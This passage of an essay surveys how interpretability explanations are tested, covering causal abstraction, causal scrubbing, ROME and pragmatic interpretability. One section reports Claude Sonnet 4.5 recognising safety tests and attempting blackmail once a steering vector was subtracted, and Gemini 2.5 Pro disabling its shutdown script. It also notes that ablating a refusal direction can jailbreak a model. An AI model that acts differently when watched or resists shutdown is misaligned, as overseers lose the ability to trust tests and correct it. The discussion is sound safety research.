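The formula also doesn't include when a prediction was made, so if an explanation implied a result all along, it makes no difference whether anyone wrote the prediction down before making the edit. In practice timing matters, because someone who sees the result first can change the explanation to fit it, and would have changed it to fit the opposite result too, so neither result is much of a test. Writing the prediction down before the edit prevents this, and so does an explanation definite enough that anyone could work out what it predicts.

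### Hacking's argument from using things as tools

Ian Hacking also put intervention at the centre of science, but for a different reason. In *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983), he argued that experiments provide the strongest evidence for the existence of unobservable things such as electrons because experimenters use them as tools, not because they test hypotheses about them. When J. J. Thomson realised in 1897 that hot cathodes were giving off tiny charged particles, almost the first thing he did was measure their mass. Hacking thought electrons were no longer hypothetical once physicists could use them to manipulate other parts of nature systematically.

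Hacking makes this argument in *Representing and Intervening*. According to the London Review of Books' review of the book, he became a realist when a friend described an experiment to detect free quarks. The experimenters changed the electric charge on a tiny ball of niobium by spraying it with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them" then they are real.

There is a similar case for calling a steering vector a real feature of the model if it reliably changes the model's behaviour and researchers can use it to study something else. But one can accept that electrons exist without accepting any particular theory of them. Hacking's argument likewise supports the claim that something in the network has this effect, but gives much less support to a claim about which algorithm the network runs. Supporting that claim requires edits for which the candidate algorithms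 predict different results.

A successful intervention also gives more reason to trust the instruments involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes someone who injects fluid into a cell or stains it while looking through a microscope. If the cell changes shape or colour as expected, the observer has more reason to trust both the microscope and the observation. Interpretability researchers often find features with software that may be misleading, so an edit that works as expected is also some evidence that the software is reliable.

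### Causal abstraction: predicting what a swap will change

Researchers have turned this idea into formal tests, one of which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on a step of the algorithm has the same result as intervening on the matching part of the network.

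Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a network that correctly adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, $S_1$, and then adds the third. The hypothesis is that a hidden neuron, $L_3$, carries $S_1$. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on [1, 3, 5]. The intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9.
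2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. The intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the 4 with the 9. The algorithm now outputs 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the same swap in the network, by running it on [1, 3, 5] with $L_3$ set to the value it took on [4, 5, 6], and see whether the output is 14.

Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues used it on their XOR networks. Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still have imperfect interchange accuracy, which shows that it isn't following the proposed algorithm.

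An output of 14 is good evidence because other hypotheses about $L_3$ predict different outputs. The table shows several of these predictions for the same starting input, [1, 3, 5].

| What $L_3$ carries | Output after a swap from [4, 5, 6] | Output after a swap from [4, 7, 6] |
|---|---|---|
| First number plus second | 14 | 16 |
| First number only | 12 | 12 |
| Second number plus third | 12 | 14 |
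| Sum of all three | 15 | 17 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 | 9 |

An output of 12 in the first experiment would rule out the original hypothesis but would not decide between two others, which both predict it. All five hypotheses predict different outputs for the swap from [4, 7, 6]. A vaguer prediction, such as "the output will change", would do little to distinguish them, because it follows from four of the five.

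The algorithm determines the right answer before each swap, so researchers cannot adjust it afterwards, but they can still choose the location after seeing the results. Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that there are astronomically many ways to match an algorithm's steps to a network's parts, and uses probes and similar methods to decide which to test. A researcher who tries a thousand locations and reports the best one has fitted the explanation to the results. That location needs another test on pairs of inputs that were not used in the search.

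### Causal scrubbing: predicting what a swap will not change

An explanation also implies that many things don't matter. The electric field around a charged wire depends on the charge and the distance, but not on whether the wire is copper or iron, and Woodward counts that irrelevance as part of the explanation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, is a method for testing such claims all at once.

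In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D computes whether at least one check succeeded. The third number and part C are irrelevant. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), the explanation permits replacing A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. It also permits replacing C's activation with one from any input. Within A, anything computed from the second and third numbers can be replaced with values from a random input.

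The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each part that the explanation includes, it picks a random input that agrees with the original on the feature which that part supposedly carries. For everything else, it picks an input without restriction. It then runs the network on this patchwork, which can combine dozens of inputs. If the explanation is right and complete, performance should barely change. Redwood reports the share of performance recovered, which is

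$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

where $L_{\text{normal}}$ is the unedited network's loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when someone randomly reassigns the correct answers.

Calling a part of a network irrelevant to a task means that the part carries no information the task needs, not that the network would work without it. The replacement values therefore come from real inputs. Using the part's value from a random input keeps it in its usual range and removes only its connection to the current input, whereas setting the part to zero or to its average tests how a slightly different network behaves.

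Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. According to Redwood's explanation, the model relies on three attention heads (separate units within an attention layer). Two check that the string begins with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The explanation recovered 88% of performance when it detailed the first two heads, 84% when it detailed only the third, and 72% when it detailed all three. Each added detail permits more replacements, so the explanation has more chances to fail. Redwood concluded that its explanation was subtly wrong in several ways.

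The method was more effective against a popular explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Redwood tested a simple version of this explanation on a two-layer model and recovered only 35% of performance. Several revisions, such as letting the head match three tokens in a row instead of one, raised this to 86%. The 35% is the more reliable result because Redwood had specified the explanation before the test, which could easily have supported it. Redwood reached 86% after using earlier scores to improve the explanation, so the revised version needs a fresh test. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the project's core contribution was its negative results about interpretability, and that these had led the team to abandon the subject.

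### Two stories about the same two neurons

Network Q from the earlier toy example shows how much the choice of measurement matters. It has inputs $x$ and $y$, neurons $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, and output $h_1 - 2h_2$. Suppose a label is 1 when the output is greater than 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs (*x*, *y*) | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
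| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One explanation of this network is that it computes "OR but not AND". In this explanation, $h_1$ stands for "at least one input is 1", $h_2$ stands for "both inputs are 1", and the output is 1 when the first is true and the second is false. The other explanation is that the network counts the ones and subtracts twice the carry, where $h_1$ is the count and $h_2$ is the digit carried when adding the inputs in binary. Both explanations give the right output for every input.

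Swapping activations doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, if we score only the label. Each of the two neurons has sixteen pairs of inputs to try, and both explanations predict the label correctly after all 32 swaps, so both have an interchange accuracy of 1.

Suppose the input is (0, 1) and we set $h_1$ to 2. In the OR story, 1 and 2 both mean "at least one", so the output should still be 1. In the counting story, the count is now 2 with nothing carried, so the output should be 2, which is what the network produces.

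This edit was already among the 32 swaps, because $h_1$ is 2 on the input (1, 1). The disagreement did not show in the label, since 1 and 2 are both greater than 0.5. Scoring the raw output instead breaks the tie without a new edit: the counting story is still right on all 32 swaps, and the OR story is right on only 20.

A defender of the OR story could fairly reply that it was only meant to explain the label. Both stories would then be true at different levels of detail, because "at least one" is a coarser description of the count. They conflict only if both are meant to predict the raw output.

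A more serious objection is that the edit separates the two stories by creating a state, with $h_1$ at 2 and $h_2$ at 0, that no input ever produces. Woodward's account suggests that the counting story is the deeper explanation, because it holds wherever the OR story does and under further edits as well, but that the OR story can still explain the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs. This answer is easy to accept here because anyone can check the arithmetic directly. In a large network, a state that no input produces might set off computations that play no part in normal behaviour.

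Causal scrubbing can test the OR story by replacing $h_1$ on (0, 1) with its value on (1, 1), because at least one input is 1 in both cases. The raw output changes from 1 to 2, which shows that the story is too coarse. Under the counting story, scrubbing can't make that replacement, because the counts differ. It can swap $h_1$ between different inputs only for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which changes nothing. So the counting story gets a perfect score, even though scrubbing never makes the edit that best supports it. Scrubbing is good at catching explanations that ignore something important, but a bold prediction about what an edit will change needs the other kind of test.

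### Edits that put explanations of language models at risk

GPT-4 wrote short descriptions, such as "days of the week", of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test of 300 descriptions that had scored especially well in the original evaluation. The researchers first observed which phrases activated each neuron. On average, a neuron was active for 64% of the phrases that fitted its description, and only half of the phrases that activated it fitted the description. The "days of the week" neuron responded to a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not to one about Thursday.

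The original scores had been high because they were based on only ten texts per neuron, five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000 and 2001". Ten texts chosen this way would almost never include "2001", so the wrong description would usually make the same predictions as the right one and could easily get a perfect score. The likelihood ratio between the two descriptions would then be close to 1.

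Huang and colleagues then tested the descriptions by swapping neurons' values. If certain neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", for example, giving them the values they take for the year 2000 should make the model answer 2001. The tasks covered numbers, verb tenses and places, and the researchers chose which neurons to swap by ranking them on how well GPT-4's descriptions scored. On most tasks, swapping these neurons had about as much effect as swapping random ones. On numbers, it had more effect than that, but far less than swapping neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words. Swapping every neuron in a layer did change the answers, so the layer contained the information, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons carried it.

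The predictions were definite before the edits, because other researchers had already published the descriptions and the test required the edited run to give the same answer as the run that supplied the replacement. But the descriptions may not have implied those predictions. A neuron could respond to years and still be one of hundreds that do, so swapping it alone should have little effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. The group swaps are stronger evidence, because swapping neurons chosen by useful descriptions should at least have more of the predicted effect than swapping neurons chosen at random.

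By contrast, the swap that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" supported the explanation it tested. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic claim that the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. If the model had simply memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin", the swap should not have changed its answer. Once California was chosen as the replacement state, the explanation allowed only one answer, so the prediction was fixed in advance even if nobody wrote it down.

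The swap is weaker evidence against another rival explanation, that the California features promote the word "Sacramento" whatever the question, because that explanation predicts the same answer. Asking for the state's largest city would distinguish the two explanations. The model should say "Los Angeles" if it looks up a fact about the state, and lean towards "Sacramento" if it only associates words.

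In a more recent experiment, from 2026, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as the one about *The Lion King*. Yavuz took the replacement activations from a run on the first step alone, which determined in advance the answer the model should move towards. The model usually moved towards that answer, but never did when Yavuz edited random neurons. This counts against the rival explanation that disturbing any dozen neurons would have had the same effect.

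## Two other views: state the assumptions first, or settle for what is useful

Even if an edit has exactly the effect that an explanation predicted, some researchers would withhold judgment until the explanation's supporters stated their other assumptions about the network. Others would be satisfied if the explanation helps people predict and control the model, whether or not it is the only correct one.

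### What a successful edit takes for granted

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) summarise the case for stating assumptions as "Validation is not identification." Validation measures what changed when researchers intervened. Identification shows why that change points to one mechanism and not another, which requires assumptions.

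In a made-up example, a model scores the right answer 10 points above the wrong one, and component A normally supplies 9 of those points. When a researcher ablates A, a backup that is normally idle supplies 7 points, so the lead falls only from 10 to 8. A researcher who assumes there is no backup will conclude that A supplies 2 points. The measurement is correct and repeatable, but the lead would also fall by 2 if A supplied only 2 points and had no backup. The result fits both cases, so the choice between them depends entirely on the assumption about backups.

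Lin and Liu list assumptions like this for four common methods. One uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary.

| Method | What researchers usually report | What they also have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The patched parts include every pathway that matters, and the patch doesn't activate a parallel one |
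| Sparse autoencoders | Turning up a feature changes behaviour | The features are the network's own units, and not one of many ways to divide up its activations |
| Causal abstraction | The algorithm and the network agree after swaps | The search found a real match between them, and not a statistical accident |
| Probing with ablation | Removing a concept changes behaviour, or fails to | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small part of activation space, and the ablation removes all of it |

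Experimental evidence already casts doubt on at least one of these assumptions. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study in which Patrick Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. If the features depend on the size chosen for the autoencoder, it is hard to maintain that either set contains the network's own units. Turning up one of those features may still change the model's behaviour, so the validation result holds even though the assumption behind the causal claim looks doubtful.

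Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt a practice from econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect states at the start what must be true for the claim to follow. A study of a job-training scheme, for instance, usually assumes that training one person doesn't affect another person's chance of getting a job. Readers who doubt this assumption know what to challenge. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the practice hasn't ended disputes among economists.

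Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and what strategy supports it. Authors would then number their assumptions, test each one or say what finding would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. Lin and Liu apply this to a well-known 2023 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues, who found a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues would have had to state their assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate other pathways, and that the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is the right thing to measure. They would also have had to test the first two.

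### Two audits of published papers

To see whether researchers already do this, Lin and Liu examined ten papers that cover the four kinds of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so with caveats. The other two separated them, and both were critiques of existing methods.

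A single person coded the ten papers, and some of the decisions are debatable. For example, Lin and Liu record the study by Huang and colleagues as having no falsifiability test, although it tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons and the descriptions did badly. Presumably Lin and Liu mean that Huang and colleagues never tested their own assumption that single neurons are the right units to study. But Huang and colleagues also swapped groups of neurons and whole layers, which is evidence about that assumption.

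For a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. Again, they found no section on identification assumptions. They judged that 19 papers substituted validation for identification if disagreements were resolved in the papers' favour, and 26 if not. Papers on activation patching did best. On the stricter count, only two of seven made the substitution, compared with all six papers on sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu credit this to earlier work on how patching can mislead.

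This audit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. An abstract rarely reveals whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so a count of 0 out of 30 was almost guaranteed. Lin and Liu call the absence of such sections their robust finding, but the ten-paper audit, which searched the main texts, is better evidence for it. The coders also agreed on only 57% of papers about how fully the papers disclosed their assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as a further sign that papers don't state their assumptions recognisably, but the coding rules may have been unclear.

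Lin and Liu chose both samples by hand and don't claim to have measured how common the problem is. Their argument doesn't depend on how common it is, because the example with the backup would be just as troubling if every paper but one had dealt with the problem.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Stronger claims require more assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), sorts claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Its main example is a model that refuses some requests.

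- **Association.** If the activations in a layer predict whether the model will refuse, one can read refusal off that layer. It doesn't follow that the layer computes refusal.
- **Intervention.** If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, edits to this layer affect refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't follow that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).
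- **Counterfactual.** If a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that in fact jailbroke it, this is a fact about that run. It doesn't follow that the same change would work for other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. This figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. They describe these as potential gaps and attribute them to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable experiments.

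They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for many claims about networks. A researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed and everything else fixed, whereas a doctor can't find out what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. It is much harder to verify a counterfactual about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as dangerous, because the researcher must first know which change to the activations amounts to recognising danger.

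Even the right kind of evidence may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up won't reveal which is which, but a magnet will. Whether an explanation can be identified likewise depends on what researchers can do to the network. Until they find an experiment that distinguishes between the remaining explanations, they should report all of them.

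Someone who judges explanations by the edits they predict can accept nearly all of this. Woodward's conditions for a fair intervention are themselves assumptions, and the best way to check for a backup is to make another edit. The two views still disagree about what to say before the assumptions are stated. Lin and Liu would withhold the causal claim until then. On the other view, a surprising prediction that comes true is already some evidence for the explanation, even if nobody has stated everything the prediction depends on. No such list could be complete anyway, because researchers can list only the assumptions they have thought of.

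Lin and Liu also address the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the standards of causal science. They reply that engineers are free to drop words like "mechanism" and "cause" and describe what their edits do. Another objection is that researchers would paste the same boilerplate into every paper. Lin and Liu can only offer reviewers guidance on telling real assumptions from perfunctory ones.

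### The case for settling for what is useful

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that what counts as a good answer to a why-question depends on what the questioner wants to know, which is a reason to worry less about rival explanations. Someone who asks why Claude answered "Austin" may want to know why it didn't say "Sacramento", or why it answered instead of refusing. The features for "Texas" help answer only the first question.

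This shows how several explanations can be correct together, but only when they answer different questions. Two accounts that place the same step of the same algorithm in different neurons do compete. Van Fraassen's more radical view, which applies to such competing accounts, was that scientists can accept a theory because it gets everything observable right, without believing its claims about things they can't observe. We can observe a neuron's activations but not what it stands for, such as "at least one input is 1". A follower of van Fraassen could use that description for as long as it works and stay neutral about whether it is true.

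Méloux and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that an explanation doesn't need to be unique and only has to predict what a network will do and help people manipulate it. By that standard, many of the explanations they counted for a single XOR network could be acceptable at once.

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has made the best-known practical case for judging research by its uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announces that the team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team claims that people can do important things with a very incomplete understanding of a model. The paper offers advice about research, not a theory of explanation, and the team doesn't claim that incompatible explanations can all be true.

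Its leading example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers there built a steering vector for test recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't know in any detail how the model recognised a test, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than the simple vector.

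Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders supports the same conclusion. The team spent much of 2024 studying them and found designs that reproduced a model's activations more accurately. But nobody could say how much accuracy was enough, or what a smaller error would make possible. The researchers learned more when they tried to use the features. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from interpretable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

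They now recommend choosing a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal researchers can't test directly, and starting with the simplest method that might work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems, they read its written reasoning and decided that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. They edited the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied, so they didn't have to look inside the network.

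Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) have since made a similar argument in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They propose judging interpretability by how far it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside the field, though they don't want to discourage exploratory work. The survey by Barez and colleagues treats pragmatic interpretability as one of six approaches, alongside an "ambitious" one that still aims for complete mechanistic understanding.

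### When two useful explanations disagree

Settling for usefulness is a problem because two explanations can be equally useful today but predict different behaviour in a case nobody has met yet. In the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting the vector raised the rate of misbehaviour from 0% to 8%. Perhaps the edit stopped the model from recognising the test, and 8% is how often it misbehaves in such situations when it treats them as real. Or perhaps the edit made the model less careful in general, and the 8% is a side effect. Both explanations fit the result, and under either one the vector is useful for producing bad behaviour to study.

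The two explanations have very different implications for someone deciding whether to release the model. If the first is right, the unedited model would misbehave about 8% of the time in similar situations outside the lab. If the second is right, it might hardly ever do so. Subtracting the vector when the model already takes a situation to be real could distinguish them. If subtracting it only removes awareness of being tested, behaviour should change little. If it makes the model careless, misbehaviour should increase.

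Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out side effects is a core difficulty of this kind of work. It reports that several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but, unlike the successful vector, didn't lead it to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. Anyone who judged the vectors only by whether the model mentioned being tested would have rated them all equally useful.

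The Gemini result has a similar gap. A model that was reluctant to be shut down, but obeyed a firm enough order, would also have complied with the edited prompt. An engineer who only needs this prompt to work can ignore whether the model was reluctant or confused. The difference matters if the model later faces a shutdown with no unfinished task to be confused about.

Joshi and colleagues object more generally that success on a proxy task supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also have succeeded on the proxy but would fail at the real goal. Anyone relying on a proxy therefore still has to deal with identifiability. In Google DeepMind's own example of a bad proxy, a lie detector that responds only to admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The team advises researchers to keep asking how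 a method could succeed on their proxy but fail at their goal. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations by editing prompts, raises the same concern about its own evaluation. That evaluation is a proxy for cases where nobody can check the answer, and it is only as good as the overlap between the causes that prompt edits can check and the ones people want to find.

A pragmatist could reply that researchers should wait until two explanations differ on something that matters before choosing between them. Waiting is sensible when mistakes do little harm and the new case is easy to test. It is much less sensible when the question is how a model will behave after release, or how models that don't exist yet will behave, and those are the cases Google DeepMind cares about most.

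The pragmatic approach already includes much testing by predicted edits. Google DeepMind says that a proxy task for understanding can be a falsifiable prediction. In one of its examples, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, then ablating that direction will jailbreak the model. The approach is persuasive as advice on which problems to work on and how to avoid fooling oneself. It gives less reason to trust an explanation in a new setting, unless the explanation's past successes have also ruled out rival explanations.

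### Other marks of a good explanation

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that prediction and usefulness are only some of the reasons to prefer an explanation. They collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science and regard these virtues as signs of truth. One is unification, the ability to account for several behaviours with the same parts. Another is being hard to vary, which means that small changes make the explanation fit the data less well, or make it more complicated without a matching gain in fit. They count practical usefulness as part of fruitfulness, which is success beyond the data that the explanation was built on.

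These virtues could help when no edit anyone has tried distinguishes between two explanations. An explanation that uses the same copying mechanism for ten tasks is more credible than ten unrelated explanations that fit equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that explanations based on circuits do poorly by this standard, because researchers mostly study one behaviour at a time. But two careful people could apply the virtues and still disagree, because the virtues can conflict and the framework's three definitions of simplicity may rank the same explanations differently.

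Unlike pluralists, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network has a unique ideal explanation. They consider a proposed explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, and not just its outputs, match the network's. Even if they are right, researchers still need a way to tell which of their candidate explanations is closest to the ideal one.

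### Where the views part

Three questions divide people who judge explanations by predicted edits, people who want the assumptions first, and pragmatists. Experiments bear on all of them.

- **Does a successful edit show where the network produces a behaviour?** Those who rely on predicted edits count it as evidence for the location that predicted it. Lin and Liu would accept this only under assumptions such as the absence of other pathways. A pragmatist may not need the location at all, provided that editing there works.
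- **Does it show what the edited part does?** For people who judge explanations by predicted edits, it does so only to the extent that rival explanations implied a different result. For Joshi and colleagues, control over an output doesn't establish that the network normally uses the edited part to represent that concept. For many practical purposes, control is enough.
- **Do explanations help people predict edits that nobody has run?** If they do, a pragmatist has a practical reason to care which explanation is right. If they don't, the case for judging explanations by predicted edits loses much of its force, and researchers might do as well to keep a record of which edits work and leave the explanations out.

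## Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is produced?

Editing one part of a network and changing a behaviour as planned does not by itself show that this part normally produces the behaviour. In 2022, researchers seemed to have located factual knowledge in language models by drawing this kind of inference from successful edits. Since then, researchers have made equally effective edits in places that no localization method had picked out.

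### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that repairs a damaged run. It compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
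2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. Everything after it recomputes.

The effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large effect means this one activation carries much of what the model needs to recover the answer.

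Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of middle MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only 1.6. Restoring activations just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to use them.

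Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers recognise the subject's name and supply facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. To test this, they tried to rewrite facts in those layers with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats one weight matrix in an MLP, $W$, as a lookup table. A list of numbers that represents the subject, the key, goes in, and a list that represents what the model knows about the subject, the value, comes out. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

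1. Find the key $k_*$. The researchers run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 random openings and average the activations that enter $W$ at the last token of the name.
2. Find the new value $v_*$. They search for an MLP output that makes the model say "Paris" but changes its continuations of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. Change $W$ so that the old key gives the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

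Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is small when $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. The edit should therefore leave most other facts unchanged.

Meng and colleagues tested the editing method ROME on 7,500 false statements. After the edit, the false answer was more likely than the true one in nearly every case, and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, where nothing should have changed, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. When an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working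 in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at every layer and at different tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject's name. Edits at layer 18, near the layers where tracing had found the largest effects, carried over best to paraphrases. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

The agreement between tracing and editing somewhat supports Meng and colleagues' account, but it holds only for averages over many facts. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If so, writing "Paris" into layer 18 should work whether or not "Seattle" was stored there before, and the edit's success can't show which layer held the original fact.

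### Tracing hardly predicts which layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the agreement between tracing and editing one fact at a time. If a fact's location matters, an edit should work better in the layers where tracing finds that fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gets right through its MLP layers, then used ROME to overwrite each fact with a false answer at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

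They then asked how much of the variation in these scores they could predict from the layer, the tracing effect at that layer, or both.

| Information used to predict edit success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect explains only 0.1 percentage points more of the variation in edit success. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, yet both methods can still change such facts.

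These percentages slightly overstate the case. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. The 94.7% attributed to the choice of layer presumably comes mostly from edits failing at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with another model and dataset, and with other measures of success, including how well edits carried over to paraphrases.

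They also tried to rescue the link between tracing and editing by changing the task. Knowing where a fact is might help more with erasing it than with replacing it. They tried four variants:

- **Tracing reversal:** make the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run.
- **Fact erasure:** make the true answer less likely.
- **Fact amplification:** make the true answer more likely still.
- **Fact forcing:** make the model give the true answer even when noise obscures the subject.

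They combined these tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning (further training), one limited to a single layer and one to five neighbouring layers. Across these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much of it unexplained, but adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The clearest link was for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Even this success is modest, because fact forcing is nearly the same task as causal tracing, as both try to recover the right answer from a noisy prompt.

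Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what several others contribute. They admit this is puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests it matters where information enters. They used only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights.

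Causal tracing can still be useful, although it doesn't show which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues think it shows where the model carries information about a fact during a run, and they note that ROME works better on average at the token that tracing picked out.

### A random attention head can work as well

Facts may be a special case because many layers contribute to recalling them. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, instead studied truthfulness, in a case where the evidence for a location looked unusually strong.

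Wang and Veitch repeated an earlier experiment on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They ran the model on true and false answers to these questions and trained a probe on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones. They then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

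The usual edit is a steering vector for each selected head, pointing from the head's average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. Wang and Veitch added these vectors while the model wrote its own answers. They scored the answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, since a model can avoid saying anything false by refusing to commit itself. For comparison, they did the same with 16 randomly chosen heads, and repeated this 16 times with different selections.

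Editing the selected heads worked much better than editing random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing random heads, a control that a careful researcher would run, often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

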